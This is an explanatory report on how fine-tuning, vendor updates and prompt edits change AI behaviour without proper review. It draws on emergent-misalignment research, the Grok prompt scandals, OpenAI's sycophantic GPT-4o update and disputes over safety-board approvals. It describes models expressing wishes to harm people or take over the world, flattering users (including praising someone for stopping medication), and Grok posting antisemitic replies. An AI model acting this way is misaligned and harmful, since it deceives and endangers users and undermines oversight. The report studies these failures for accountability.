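In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. When they then asked the model about other things, its answers sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. They called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected because the results were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

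Betley's team used two comparisons to test whether the insecure code was responsible. GPT-4o trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way. A model trained on the same insecure code, but with an explanation that the user wanted it for teaching, did not become misaligned in ordinary tests either. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to produce the effect. The misaligned model may have learned something closer to deceiving the user than to writing bad software.

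Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 5,400 training examples, keeping another 600 for checking. On the eight original questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 7.5% of the time after training on insecure code and 0.2% after training on secure code. The gap was widest when they asked the model to make a wish or say what it would do as ruler of the world, and narrow when a user said they were bored. They also asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed it. The version trained on secure code said it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

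A common safety test would have missed almost all of this. Schreiber and Goldstein also gave GPT-4o a standard set of harmful requests, and it refused 98.1% of them after training on insecure code and 99.0% after training on secure code. An approver who saw only those figures would probably have approved the model.

Other kinds of training data can have the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an open model with 70 billion parameters went from 0% to 40.7% misaligned answers after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. *Position* (2026) reports rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after training on aesthetic and scatological preferences, with no malicious examples.

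The teaching explanation protected models less completely than it first seemed to. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models that were trained on insecure code with that explanation and looked well behaved under the default system prompt. They gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when the prompt said that the user was teaching a cybersecurity class. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar gap in GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers 0.6% of the time in standard tests and 7.3% of the time when the context resembled the training. The gap nearly vanished when GPT-4.1, rather than another model, had written the training answers.

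One team could fine-tune a model, test it properly and find nothing wrong. Months later, a colleague could add a harmless-looking sentence to the system prompt and trigger behavior that the fine-tuning had introduced. The team and the colleague would each have made a defensible decision about their own change.

However, emergent misalignment is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and found the effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models fared worse in their experiments, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which tested eight open models on 13 training sets, found no clear relationship with size. The subject of the training also matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, although the test questions about safety and harm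 were close to what that training had taught.

They also found that misalignment from training on insecure code usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of its task. In five of seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Stopping early requires saving and testing intermediate versions, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the finished model. A lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, removed about three-quarters of the misalignment in GPT-4o.

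If a company regrets a fine-tune, restoring the previous version is more dependable than trying to train the fault away. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained one model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to fix the model, and it stayed well behaved through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid improvement disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

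Most of these experiments used deliberately bad examples, and a school company that fine-tunes a model on good tutoring sessions has no reason to expect such extreme behavior. But the results show that it is unsafe to retest a model only on the subject of its training. A team that had taught a model to write code would naturally check its code, but much of the damage in these experiments appeared in other subjects.

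### When a supplier updates an approved product

A hospital or bank that buys an AI product usually reviews it once, before people start to depend on it, but the supplier keeps changing it. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, argues that a routine update can alter a system's behavior without anyone reviewing the system again, because the customer's formal process still refers to the original authorization. The product stays on the risk register, and as far as the customer can tell, nothing has changed.

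University Hospitals in Cleveland had this problem with software that estimates calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of heart disease. Carey reports in *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* that the supplier replaced version 1.3 with version 1.4 across the hospital system and advertised "enhanced diagnostic performance". It did so under a type of plan that lets makers of medical AI carry out a limited set of changes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted in advance.

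Radiologists noticed that the scores had shifted, and researchers ran both versions on scans from 110 patients. The new version detected eight of ten stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, while the old one had detected none. But in patients without stents, the average calcium score fell from 452.7 to 288.5. Eighteen patients moved from the moderate category to the minimal one, and another moved from severe to minimal.

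The radiologists preferred the old version in most cases and did not rely on the new one. They could not simply switch back, and at the time of Carey's article they were still discussing with the supplier what to do. The comparison establishes that the scores changed, but the evidence that the old scores were more accurate is weaker because it rests largely on the radiologists' judgment. Even if nobody broke a rule, the hospital ended up with a tool that behaved differently from the one it had installed.

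Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) recounts how researchers built and tested Tessa, a chatbot used by the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity. Tessa could give only prewritten answers until 2022, when Cass, the company that ran it, added generative AI as part of what it called a systems upgrade. The charity and Cass disagree about whether the charity had agreed to this change. In May 2023 Tessa advised a woman with a history of eating disorders to cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day. The charity took the chatbot down less than 24 hours after receiving her screenshots.

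The charity's chief executive said that Cass had never told the charity about the change and that the charity would not have approved it. The head of Cass said the contract covered the upgrade. Both could be true, since a contract may permit a change that the customer never hears about. In either case, the researchers' tests no longer applied to the product the charity was recommending to patients. The charity could still withdraw Tessa, but only after someone outside had found the problem. The charity had also passed on screenshots of bad advice in October 2022. Cass says those answers came from the prewritten script, but a leader of the original research team denies writing them.

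Since October 2024, regulations have required British hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionizing radiation, including its current version. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists also advises departments to check performance after updates. It gives the example of a tool that measures lung nodules, small growths that can be early cancers. An audit compared the versions from before and after an update, and they detected different numbers of nodules in 80% of the scans. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up care.

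A customer can also cause such a shift even if nobody updates the AI. In another of the college's examples, a breast-screening site upgraded the software that processes its mammograms. The unchanged AI tool then flagged nearly half of all scans for recall, three times its earlier rate. Staff had to adjust the tool's threshold to suit the new images.

A language model that a bank rents through an API may change without a new version number. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 access points, or endpoints, at ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible first tokens of a reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so they looked for lasting shifts. They counted 37 suspected changes at seven providers, nearly all involving models with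 published weights, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

Of the providers asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Nebius, one of the two that declined, added that it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or other infrastructure, so 37 is not a count of secret model replacements. Still, published weights did not guarantee customers a stable service, because the provider decides how to run them.

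Even a customer who can choose a fixed version can usually keep it only for a while. *Your Model Is a Dependency* (Soto Valero, 2026) notes that suppliers retire models on a published schedule. Large buyers can ask for better terms. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes a US government procurement clause, in force since October 19, 2026, that combines notice of a model change with access to the successor and tests run by the buyer. A small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get the same terms.

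### Small to make, small in effect

Companies and regulators often judge a change to a model by the resources used to make it. Europe's rule of thumb for modified models, for example, is based on computing power. By that measure, a prompt edit doesn't count as a change because it involves no training. Such measures are convenient because a company knows the figures before it releases anything.

The effect of a change in the model depends largely on how people use its output. A programmer who reads every line may notice slightly worse code and correct it, while an automated pipeline may pass the code through several more tasks before anyone notices. A somewhat lower calcium score matters most when it moves a patient into another risk category. Technical alarms can also flag changes that matter little. Chauvin and colleagues can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but one shift they recorded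 was probably a superficial change in how the software turns tokens into text.

An engineer who asks for a safety review only when an edit seems important is guessing at its effect, mostly from how small the edit looks. Anthropic's new rule for Claude Code prompts sends even one-line edits through broad evaluations, so engineers no longer have to make that guess. How well the rule works still depends on what those evaluations measure.

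## Prompt edits made outside review: Grok in 2025

A rule like Anthropic's works only if nobody can edit the prompt without following it. xAI had a review process for Grok's prompt by May 2025, but someone bypassed it. This was one of three times in 2025 that Grok's instructions led to a scandal over its behavior on X, the social network. xAI disowned the edits that led to the February and May scandals, but not the two changes that preceded the one in July.

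### February: sources to ignore

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users on X found a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could find it because xAI let users read the prompt.

Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI and its chief engineer, confirmed the edit. Babuschkin said an employee had pushed the change, believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. He also said that xAI reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk was never involved.

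He did not say when the employee added the line, so nobody outside xAI knows how long it was there. He also didn't say whether xAI had a review process the employee should have used. His account suggests that one person could change the live prompt alone. He still concluded that "the system is working as it should", since the prompt was open and users had caught the problem. But this system relied on users to notice an edit after it had reached the public.

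Removing the line did not fully restore the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some adjustment to the output. An ordinary model update could have had the same effect, so the tests don't establish that anyone intended the change. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be more open about such methods.

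### May: "white genocide"

The edit of May 14 affected the bot that replies when X users tag Grok in a post. xAI said the new text directed the bot to give "a specific response on a political topic". For several hours that day, many people who asked about something else got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

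Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show and asked whether it was true. Newsday (2025) reported that Grok replied with comments about attacks on white farmers. Golbeck noticed that Grok made nearly identical points whatever the question, although chatbot answers normally vary. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and that it was appearing far more often than intended.

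The replies had stopped by Thursday, and someone had deleted them from X. xAI explained itself late that day, nearly two days after the edit, but did not say exactly when it had restored the old prompt. VentureBeat noted that xAI also did not name anyone, give technical details or explain how the edit had passed the approval process.

xAI never published the offending text. A supposed copy circulated, but it came from Grok, and a model can invent a prompt as well as repeat one. That copy included an instruction to be skeptical of mainstream narratives. The Decoder thought this might explain why, on May 15, Grok also questioned whether six million Jews died in the Holocaust. But the official prompt that xAI published the same day told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. The approved text could therefore have contributed too.

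### July: a new prompt and some old instructions

In June 2025 Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's published prompt over the July 4 weekend. The new lines instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that users complained about partisan answers, including one saying that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

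At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI also updated some code that prepares posts for Grok. The next day Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched the bot off on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the code update.

xAI's explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, blames the code update. It had unexpectedly added a set of "deprecated" instructions, meaning obsolete text that engineers had left in the code. Staff ran experiments to find out which lines mattered and identified three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with extremist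 posts when it should have refused.

The timing supports this account. The published prompt changed at least a day before the code did, and the complaints that Quiroz-Gutierrez collected were about partisanship, not praise of Hitler. But Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without prompting from users, which makes them hard to explain as echoes of their posts. The old and new instructions also pushed Grok in a similar direction, so they may have had a stronger effect together, as Anthropic believes happened when it combined a length limit with other prompt changes.

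The underlying model may also have been at fault. Ian Bicking, a software developer quoted in Willison (2026), argued that a prompt edit could not push other companies' models into Nazism. xAI said it tests its models before connecting them to the bot, but outsiders had little way to judge those tests. When xAI released its next model, Grok 4, that same week, it published no safety report or details of its internal evaluations, according to Fortune (2025).

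### What made a change authorized

| | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | A line protecting Musk and Trump from criticism | A set response on a political topic | New published lines, then a code update that added old ones |
| Route | One employee, who asked nobody | Someone got around code review | Apparently xAI's normal process |
| Who noticed | Users | Users and journalists | xAI staff, by the company's account, the next morning |
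| Time live | Not disclosed | Several hours | About 16 hours for the old instructions |
| Whom xAI held responsible | A former OpenAI employee | An unnamed employee, by implication | No person; it blamed the code |
| Still undisclosed | The editor's name, and whether any review existed | The editor, the text and the way around review | Who wrote the old instructions, and who approved the update |

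xAI never called the July code update unauthorized. As far as anyone outside knows, engineers reviewed and released it in the usual way. But whoever approved it probably thought they were approving a change to code, and users got a change to Grok's instructions as well. At least one of those instructions had once been official, because the wording about being "extremely skeptical" also appears in the prompt xAI published in May. An approval given months earlier, if there was one, can hardly count as permission to bring the text back by accident.

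The new lines in the published prompt were company policy. xAI withdrew them after Grok's antisemitic posts but allowed "politically incorrect" answers again on July 15, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, which summarizes the newspaper's investigation. If xAI was right that the old instructions had caused the posts, restoring the new lines was at least consistent.

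The Times put 41 political questions to Grok, using the successive prompts xAI had published. By July 11, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. Its answers on social issues such as abortion still leaned left. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, which suggests that the prompts caused most of the difference.

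Musk sometimes demanded changes in public. WBUR (2025) reported that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns. By that summer he was constantly at xAI's offices, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*.

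xAI had condemned the May edit for directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and the overnight fix seems to have done much the same. The clearest difference is that Musk ran the company and had the authority to ask for it. He also did so under his own name, so people knew whom to criticize. But authority to make an edit is no evidence that anyone tested it, and a night leaves little time for testing.

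### Testing the "rogue employee" account

Press reports and Grok's own replies popularized the idea of a rogue employee. Grok blamed one in May, after xAI had published its statement. Earlier, it had told users that it was "instructed by my creators at xAI" (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*). Neither reply is useful evidence of who typed the edit, because a chatbot can at best repeat its prompt or what people are posting about it, and neither source would identify that person.

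Some of the evidence supports xAI's account. The May edit was clumsy and embarrassed the company, which admitted that its review had failed. Musk could also get Grok's answers changed openly, as he did in the summer, so he had little need for anyone to bypass review.

On the other hand, both disowned edits suited Musk. One shielded him from criticism, and the other promoted a claim he had been making, in the same week that the Trump administration brought a group of white South Africans to the United States as refugees. The hour of the May edit doesn't rule him out either. Gizmodo (2025) pointed out that 3:15 a.m. in California was 1:15 p.m. in Qatar, where Musk was about to land, but said it had no proof he was involved.

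Gizmodo raised another possibility, that employees saw Grok contradicting Musk and decided on their own to tilt its answers. This would also fit Babuschkin's description of the February editor as someone who thought the change would help. In that case, the editor would have broken procedure to please Musk, and the company's culture would share the blame even if nobody gave an order. There is no direct evidence for this either.

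As of December 2026, nobody has publicly established who made the May edit or whether anyone senior ordered it. Babuschkin denied that Musk was involved in the February edit, but xAI's statement in May did not mention Musk. The company said it had investigated thoroughly, but it published only its conclusion. Access logs and the edit's history could probably identify at least whose account made the change.

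### The promised remedies

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review "every prompt change". It also promised to add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

Publishing the prompts made changes to them easier to check. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. xAI added a line telling it to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Anyone could read the new line, see when xAI had published it and test whether it worked. The episode also shows that a prompt can leave out much of what shapes a model's behavior. According to xAI, no instruction had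 told the model to look up Musk's views, and it had done so after reasoning that it had no opinions of its own.

A published prompt shows what text a company released and when, but it can't prove that the chatbot received exactly that text. xAI publishes its prompts as templates, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks xAI's prompt collection. Software fills in the gaps in a template for each request, and other software can add text before the result reaches the model.

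Outsiders have found one clear mismatch between the published prompts and those xAI used. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison checked xAI's July explanation against the GitHub history and found that the line about offending people who are politically correct had never appeared there. For 16 hours, anyone who consulted GitHub would have read a prompt without the instructions that xAI later blamed. Willison could make the comparison only because xAI quoted the missing text. He noted that staff updated the collection by hand and recommended that xAI publish each new prompt there automatically on deployment.

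Publishing prompts automatically would ensure that nobody forgets to do it, but it would miss text that other code adds later, as happened in July. Users can also try to get the chatbot to print its prompt. If several people get the same words by different methods, the words are probably genuine, though the chatbot may have left something out. Firm proof would require attestation, a technical guarantee of what is running. The Times experiment is also limited because it tested the prompts xAI had published, which may not have included everything Grok received on X.

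xAI has not described its extra checks on employees in any detail. They may have worked exactly as intended in July, since nobody has suggested that an employee evaded review that month. But a check on people who edit the prompt does nothing about a code update that adds text to it, or about an edit that the head of the company wants. The risk framework that xAI (2025) issued that December describes layers of safeguards against malicious users, who had no part in the edits of February and May.

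The monitoring team should have made the biggest difference in July. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8, so the bot stayed on for more than three hours afterwards, even if "morning" means just before noon. xAI could have switched off the bot before finding the cause. It has not said whether the round-the-clock team was working by then or who had the authority to stop the bot. In its July explanation, xAI said it had since added monitoring tools and pre-release checks.

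### The record through 2026

xAI did not keep up its publication of prompts. By the end of May 2026, SourcePulse showed no update to the collection for six months. Grok's prompt may not have changed in that time, but that would be surprising after a summer in which xAI rewrote it several times within two weeks. In April, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products, so he evidently no longer counted xAI.

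SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, became xAI's parent, and by November 2026 Grok's maker was called SpaceXSI. In March, after a series of staff departures, Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Outsiders can't tell whether the review process promised in May 2025 survived the rebuilding. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a prospectus for its stock market listing, warns investors that Grok's "Unhinged" voice mode and similar features increase the risk of misinformation and abusive content. The company chose to offer these features, so a better check on unauthorized edits would not remove that risk.

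In July 2026 xAI again responded to a scandal by publishing material, in this case the code of its coding agent, Grok Build. Users had discovered that the agent could upload the entire folder in which they ran it to xAI's cloud storage. One person reported seeing it upload private keys, a password manager's database, documents, photos and videos. xAI disabled the feature and promised to delete the data. It released the code, which Willison measured at 844,530 lines, all at once and without the history of earlier versions, so programmers could inspect the agent as it stood that day but could not see who had added the uploads or when. In November, Dent (2026) reported in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* that a flaw in Grok Build had exposed data from thousands of users, including the company itself.

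In June 2026 an engineer named Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). Kim worked on reassessing Grok's political bias after the "MechaHitler" posts of July 2025, according to Сизов's summary of the complaint (2026, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*). In October a former xAI engineer also testified about Grok's safety risks to the New York City Council, according to Kang (2026, *xAI Safety*). The reported allegations concern the priority xAI gave to safety and do not identify who edited the prompt in May 2025. If Kim's case reaches discovery, internal records about the July posts could become public.

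## Approvals skipped, overridden or given on partial information: OpenAI

Whoever edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 had to get around a review, but more powerful people have other options. A chief executive can tell colleagues that a review isn't needed, a partner company that already has a model can release it to users, and executives can listen to a warning and launch anyway. OpenAI has published a frank account of a launch that went ahead despite a warning. Most of the other evidence about the company comes from former employees and directors, some of whom testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against it.

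### How the flattering GPT-4o got through

OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments to a model's training independently, then combines them into one new version and evaluates that version for launch. The adjustments in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data, among other things. Each had looked beneficial on its own.

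The feedback change affected reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

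OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no measurements of how much each change contributed. The system prompt may also have played a part. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's account discusses only training as the cause. If McLaughlin was right, the emergency prompt edit that followed partly repaired an earlier prompt.

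Before launch, the combined version went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update | Power over the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good | Informed the decision |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some concern about tone and style; "slightly off" | Could warn |
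| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported | Could block |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | Tipped the decision |

None of these checks measured flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, prohibited sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The company had tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts), but it mostly used them to track progress rather than to block a launch.

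The remaining check came from expert testers, who spend significant time talking to each new model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. An executive who heard only that the tone had changed or that something felt off would have had trouble knowing what to fix.

The new version did well in an A/B test with a small group of users, but this was weaker evidence than it seemed, even if it looked more objective than the testers' unease. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, which were also among the things the test measured. A model that had learned to please people would therefore tend to do well in both the training and the test.

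OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and a week later said this was "the wrong call". Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the judgment of people who had used the model.

The testers could apparently warn about the release but not block it. The safety evaluations could block it, but OpenAI had designed them mainly to catch people misusing the model, and a model that flatters ordinary users can easily pass such a test. OpenAI identifies whoever made the decision only as "we", and in July 2025 Georgetown Law was still asking who had been accountable for authorizing the release. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, said while answering questions on Reddit that the company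 "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. Her public explanation doesn't establish that she made the decision.

Georgetown Law also points to pressures on safety work in the weeks before the launch, including, according to the Financial Times, substantial cuts to the time and resources OpenAI gave to safety testing. More time might have helped the testers identify what bothered them, but it would not have improved the automated tests much, because OpenAI had no launch test for flattery.

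### From Thursday to Tuesday

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and monitored early usage and feedback for two days after finishing it. Users reported that ChatGPT had praised a business plan to sell excrement on a stick, and had told someone who had stopped taking medication that it was proud of them. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended.

Staff edited the system prompt that night because that was quick to do, and OpenAI says the new text reduced much of the harm. The rollback took until Tuesday because staff wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. OpenAI does not say what tests the new prompt went through.

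The people who could repair the model worked at OpenAI, as did those who had approved it, and the company reversed its decision within days. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a short delay exposed many of them to the faulty version.

### Making behavior a reason to block a launch

OpenAI's main remedy was to treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, as it already did with other safety risks. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behavior for each launch, and to block a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, and planned to let volunteers try some versions early.

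OpenAI did not announce the April update beforehand because it expected people to notice little difference. It now says there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and has promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

Under these rules, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update, but it might not have. OpenAI did not say how many testers must object, how strongly, or who decides whether a concern is serious enough. The same people could formally consider a similarly vague warning and still launch because users liked the update. Georgetown Law noted three months later that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had carried out its promises. The frameworks OpenAI has published since 2025 deal with catastrophic risks, so they don't settle the question either.

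### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Some of the most disputed approvals at OpenAI involved the Deployment Safety Board, which it shared with Microsoft, its largest partner. In a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said the two companies had set up the joint board's processes in 2021. They had agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". Staff documented the risks they had found and what they had done about them, and the board reviewed these records. Microsoft then separately reviewed the product in which it planned to use the model. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the statement as *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* and dates it to October 26, 2023.

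Microsoft cited GPT-4 as a model that had gone through the joint process. Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft had already tried it on the public by then. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, told The New York Times in 2024 (in a story republished by NZ Herald) that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval, and that the board found out through reports of Bing behaving strangely toward users. He said the board then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

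Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied this when the story first appeared, saying the tests in India had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. This seems inconsistent with Microsoft's earlier statement that the joint board's processes dated from 2021, although the body may simply have changed its name or form. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said in a general reply that the company was proud of its record of providing the "most capable and safest AI systems".

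Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and he was not under oath. Sworn evidence came in May 2026, when Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified for Musk. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it. She did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she objected to the precedent because, once its models became more powerful, the company would need processes that people reliably followed.

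Campbell's testimony contradicts Shaw's denial about which model Microsoft used. Her account carries more weight than Kokotajlo's because she gave it under oath, but she was repeating what she had heard from colleagues, and the two may have had the same source. The test probably took place roughly as they describe. It is less clear that the safety board was powerless afterwards. If Shaw is right that the board or its predecessor approved the 2023 release, the board may have let the rollout continue because it had looked at the model and found it acceptable.

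Disagreement over what "first release" meant could also explain how such a test went ahead. Someone at Microsoft might have regarded a limited trial in one country as preparation for a release. But the trial reached real users, and the agreed trigger, as Microsoft later described it, included "downstream deployment". Microsoft ran Bing, so once it had the model, it could start a trial without the safety board's approval.

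### What Altman told colleagues and directors

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, which is a reconstruction of events and not testimony. It says that in the winter of 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. The summary also says that Altman did not tell the directors about the test in India.

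Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described a similar incident in a recorded deposition that the court played on May 6, 2026. She said under oath that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said "No," according to a Verge report carried by TechYes (2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's general counsel.

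Her answer is stronger evidence that the statement was false than of why Altman made it. Futurism's *Under Oath* says he told her this "incorrectly", which leaves room for a misunderstanding. But Murati described a pattern, testifying that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. She also called her criticism "completely management related", so she was not accusing him of wanting to release a dangerous model.

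The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, quoting Business Insider, reports testimony the next day, apparently from the former director Tasha McCauley, that Altman had misled others about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released it without one (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). But TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, a secondhand account of the deposition, says that Murati made sure the model went through the safety board anyway. Molo's version is less likely, because a lawyer's contention is not evidence and Murati was in a position to know.

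Molo put his version of events to David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was judging facts Molo had asked him to assume and did not testify that they were true.

Altman testified on May 12. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that he rejected Musk's central claim, that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, and said that Musk had wanted to control and profit from the company himself. That denial does not settle what Altman had told Murati about the legal department. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell said that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's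 *Live updates* (2026). The suit was about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict did not decide whether Altman described the safety board's decisions accurately.

### Directors who learned of ChatGPT from Twitter

OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but they depended on him for much of what they knew about the company. Toner first gave her account in a podcast in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" when OpenAI launched it in 2022. She also said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Fortune, 2024). As a result, she said, they could hardly tell how well those processes were working or what might need to change.

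She repeated part of this when she testified at the trial. According to The Verge's live coverage (Lopatto, 2026), she said she found out about ChatGPT by seeing screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised that nobody had told her, since "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company, though this is her interpretation and not, like seeing the screenshots, something she experienced herself.

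Toner complained that she had received no notice of ChatGPT's release, not that the directors had voted against it and lost. A company's directors don't have to approve each product, but OpenAI's were supposed to keep the company to a mission in which safety was central. If they heard of a product after the public did, they could only react to it.

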